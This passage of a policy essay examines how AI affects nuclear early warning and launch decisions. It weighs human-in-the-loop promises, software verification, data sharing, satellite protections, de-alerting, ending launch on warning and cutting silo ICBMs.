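If a program discarded a faint heat signal before any officer saw it, it would probably break the 2022 American promise, because the decision to discard evidence of an attack is critical to informing the president and no person would have approved it. It wouldn't break the Biden–Xi understanding, since a president would still make any decision to fire.

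The second program keeps re-ranking targets, and an officer approves each new list with a click. Every promise in the table allows this, even if the officer has ten seconds to look at 200 changes. The third program is a language model that summarises intelligence and wrongly describes a dispersal of missile trucks as preparation for an attack. If an officer reads the summary and passes it on, a human is in the loop, but the error still reaches the president.

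The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires a person to select and authorise the targets that a weapon engages. This makes sense for a missile battery but barely applies to the last case, the summary. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the Arms Control Association calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". The association also notes that states have agreed no definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, and that the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into practice.

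A more useful promise would describe what the person must be able to do. For example, it could require that an officer see sensor data the AI has not processed, have a fixed minimum time to examine it, and have the authority to reject the AI's assessment. The experiments with aircraft pictures suggest that officers accept bad advice less often when they can check it, so access to other evidence probably matters more than the authority to reject the assessment.

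### Why a promise about software is hard to verify

Inspectors could confirm that a launch system needs two people to turn physical keys by examining the keys and wiring. Software is harder to check because an engineer can replace it in minutes. Inspectors might record a program's digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it on a later visit. A match would show that the same program was still on that computer, but not which other computers supplied its data or whether the state had a second command post that the inspectors never visited.

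Inspection would also be dangerous for the state that allowed it, because anyone who studied a warning program closely enough to confirm that a person controlled it might learn how to deceive it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, recommends that governments recognise how hard it is to verify limits on AI, and that they manage the risk through limits they impose on themselves.

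A limit that a state imposes on itself can prevent an accident with its own forces whether or not a rival believes in it, but it does much less to reassure that rival. Several changes of posture are easier to verify because satellites or inspectors can see them.

| Measure | Step it changes | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate warning channels | confirming an attack | no |
| Test standards for AI | approving software for use | only if the state shares its results |
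| Sharing launch data | explaining an unexpected launch | partly, against its own sensors |
| Limits on attacks against warning satellites | judging why a satellite has failed | yes for close approaches, hardly for hacking |
| Lower alert levels | firing after an order | partly, with inspections |
| No launch on warning | deciding whether to fire before impact | no |
| Fewer silo missiles | weighing what would be lost by waiting | yes, from space |

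### Separate warning channels and test standards

A government could require that satellite and radar data reach officers through separate programs before anyone recommends a launch. This is meant to keep the programs from making the same errors, since even a small proportion of shared errors can cancel the benefit of better software.

A rule that ignored fused data would lose some warning of faint attacks. Waiting for radar confirmation would also leave a president about two minutes to decide in Blair's timeline of a Russian ICBM attack, and perhaps no time in an attack from a nearby submarine. Opponents can add that an enemy might destroy the radars first, preventing confirmation.

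Commanders could reduce this drawback by requiring different evidence for different actions. A fused alert could be enough to move the president to safety, start bomber engines or fire a missile interceptor. An ICBM launch would need two separate confirmations because ICBMs, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled. This rule would still hinder some plans, mainly those to save the silo missiles from a surprise attack.

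Test standards would apply earlier, when the military decides whether to accept a program. A standard could, for example, allow the radar software to repeat no more than 1 per cent of the satellite software's errors. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would have to plant about 300 satellite errors and find that the radar software repeated none of them. If it repeated one, they would need about 475 in all. They would have to rerun the test with new errors after any important update, because developers might have tuned the software to pass the old ones.

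Shanahan proposes a simpler rule for language models: officials should disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The rule would not weaken deterrence, but it might achieve little once nearly every report involved some AI, because staff would stop noticing the label. A disclosure would be harder to ignore if it listed each claim that came from a model and the person who had checked it.

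Critics of strict standards can argue that slow approval would keep old software in service when a new version gives fewer false alarms. This objection is serious for warning systems, where an outdated filter is also a danger. It is a reason to test both versions on the same cases before deciding whether to accept the new one.

### Sharing launch data

A 1971 agreement already requires the United States and Russia to tell each other at once if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create a risk of nuclear war. A 1988 agreement requires them to give at least 24 hours' notice before launching any ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and to name the launch and impact areas. China is not a party to either agreement.

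Sharing sensor data would do more to reduce the danger. For a few weeks around New Year 2000, when both governments feared computer failures, Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to monitor American warning data. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

Such a centre would help most with launches that neither side intended as an attack on the other. Russian officers puzzled by a rocket from Norway could have asked whether American satellites had seen it and where it came from. The centre would help much less if the suspected attacker was the country supplying the data. American officers who saw a track from Siberia could not safely dismiss it because a Russian colleague told them nothing had happened.

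Shared data can also reveal a sensor's weaknesses. If Russia fired ten small rockets and the United States reported only eight, Russia would learn which two the United States had missed. Limiting the exchange to large missiles and space rockets would avoid most of this problem, since every major power assumes that the others can see those.

States could also use the exchange to share labelled recordings of their own test launches, which engineers could use to check whether an AI classifier recognises them. Military planners would probably resist, because the same recordings could help an opponent's missile defence recognise the missiles in wartime. Recordings of civilian space launches carry less risk and would still help train software to recognise harmless rockets.

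Governments might also share parts of their warning procedures. The United States could tell China, for instance, that it would not prepare its nuclear forces solely because it had lost one satellite. That might prevent the chain of reactions that can follow an attack on a satellite with both conventional and nuclear uses. But an opponent who knows exactly what triggers a response could stay just below that threshold, so governments would want to explain the kinds of evidence they look for without giving the thresholds.

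### Limits on attacks against warning satellites

A ban on attacking warning satellites would give officials more reason to treat a satellite failure as an accident, and to be alarmed if they found evidence of an attack. New START included a promise not to interfere with satellites and other technical means of checking compliance, but it lapsed with the treaty.

The United States announced in 2022 that it would no longer test missiles that destroy satellites by flying directly into them. The pledge prevents debris but doesn't cover jamming, hacking, lasers or any attack in wartime. A laser can blind a warning satellite, leaving it as useless as if it had been destroyed.

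States could agree on minimum distances that other spacecraft must keep from the few large satellites in geosynchronous orbit. If the limit were 500 kilometres and an intruder approached at 50 metres a second, the owner would have nearly three hours to notice, ask for an explanation and perhaps move the satellite. Telescopes on the ground and in space could monitor compliance. The same rule would not make sense in low orbit, where hundreds of satellites constantly cross one another's paths.

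The main obstacle to a ban on close approaches to satellites is that China would lose a way to blind American missile defences in a war over Taiwan, and it has little reason to accept that without getting something in return. American commanders might object too, since they could no longer inspect or threaten Chinese satellites at close range. The ban would be easier to accept if each side used some satellites only for nuclear warning, but that would mean buying a second set of satellites.

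The United States is moving to many low-orbit satellites, which makes the loss of any one less alarming. This costs much more than a promise but doesn't depend on China's consent.

### Lower alert levels

Taking missiles off alert means adding a physical step that crews must complete before launch. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took 450 older Minuteman II missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded by standing down about 500 Soviet ICBMs. Maintenance crews can take a silo missile off alert by locking a safety switch inside the silo, and launch officers cannot undo this from their underground centre. Removing the warheads and storing them elsewhere would take longer to undo and be easier for inspectors to confirm.

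No false alarm lasting a few minutes could then cause an ICBM launch, however convincing the software made it look. But nearly all the silo missiles would be useless against a surprise attack.

The Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review rejected taking missiles off alert because doing so could start a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. This is a real problem. If 40 crews each needed two hours to restore one missile, 400 missiles would take 20 hours. Satellites would detect the trucks on their way to the silos, and software that compares images could report them within minutes of a pass. An opponent might think it had only those 20 hours to strike. Mobile launchers create much the same danger when they leave their garrisons.

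The race would be worse if either side needed its silo missiles to retaliate. A country with enough submarines at sea could leave the switches locked throughout a crisis, but its leaders would have to trust the submarines to retaliate and resist pressure from commanders to restore the missiles as a precaution.

American law also limits changes to the missile force. For years Congress has used the annual defence acts to bar the Pentagon from spending money to lower the alert level of its ICBMs or to reduce their number below 400. Unless Congress lifts these restrictions, the Pentagon can do more to change the software that warns of an attack than the readiness of the missiles.

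### An end to launch on warning

A president could keep the missiles on alert but order planners to stop relying on launch on warning. Crews could still fire the surviving missiles quickly once nuclear explosions had confirmed the attack. The order would require no new equipment, and the congressional ban on taking missiles off alert would probably not prevent it.

Waiting for explosions before launching would do more than better AI to prevent a war caused by a false warning. In a hypothetical example, a false alarm passes every check once in 100 years, and a president who receives it has a 10 per cent chance of launching. A mistaken launch then happens about once in 1,000 years. Software that made such alarms ten times rarer would reduce that to about once in 10,000 years. A president who always waited for explosions would never launch because of a false alarm, even if the software didn't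 improve.

The United States would lose most of its silo missiles in a large attack, about 384 of 400 in the earlier example of two warheads per silo. It would keep its submarines at sea. If they carried two-thirds of the roughly 970 submarine warheads, about 650 would remain, enough to destroy any country's government, armed forces and largest cities. On those numbers, the United States could retaliate without launching early.

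Defenders of launch on warning have three stronger arguments than the one about the number of warheads. First, the option may deter an attack even if no president would use it, because an attacker who can't be sure the silos will still be full has less reason to strike them. Second, submarines might one day become easier to find, or lose contact with commanders. Third, a president who waits might die in the first explosions. This last argument deserves the most attention because the usual answer to it is to let other people order a launch if the president is dead. Giving that authority to too many people would replace the risk that a president launches hastily with the risk that a general launches by mistake.

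In a 2013 compromise, the Obama administration told the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans, because a surprise disarming strike was very unlikely, but to keep the ability to do it. Whoever is president during an alarm would still have to decide under time pressure whether to launch. A firmer version of this policy would require the president to wait for the first explosion before launching, unless he or she had already changed the rule when there was no alarm.

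Rivals could not verify such a rule, and Russia would find it harder to copy because it relies more on ICBMs. China is in a better position because nearly all its ICBM warheads are still in storage. Leaving them there would be easier than giving up launch on warning after building an entire force around it. But Chinese leaders would want some reason to believe that their missile trucks could survive, and American progress in tracking those trucks gives them reason to doubt it.

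### Fewer missiles in silos

With fewer silo-based ICBMs, a leader would have less to lose by waiting. ICBMs carry about 29 per cent of the American warheads deployed on missiles. If the United States kept 150 ICBMs and made no other change, that share would fall to about 13 per cent. There would still be pressure to launch early, but an adviser would find it harder to argue that the country had to fire now or lose its deterrent.

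Supporters of the silos reply that keeping more of them forces an attacker to use more warheads, since attacking all 400 would take 800 warheads and attacking 150 would take only 300. Without any silos, the main American nuclear forces outside submarines on patrol would be at two submarine bases and three bomber bases, which an enemy could attack with a handful of weapons. Some supporters fear that so small an attack would look tempting.

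A strike on the silos would still leave the submarines at sea, so the attacker would have started a nuclear war without disarming its opponent. The strongest argument for keeping the silos is that they insure against a breakthrough in finding submarines. But in 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the new Sentinel missiles would cost about $141 billion, and the silos draw hundreds of warheads onto the states around them if deterrence fails.

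Cutting the American silo force might also reduce the pressure on China. With 400 fewer warheads on ICBMs, the United States could not aim two warheads at each Chinese silo without using most of its submarine warheads. China might not respond with restraint, which is why many American strategists would rather trade silo missiles in a treaty than give them up unilaterally.

States could at least check compliance with such a treaty. Satellites can confirm that a state has blown up or filled in a silo, but they can't show whether an intact silo contains a missile. A limit on loaded silos would therefore need inspectors, who visited American and Russian bases under New START but have never had that access in China.
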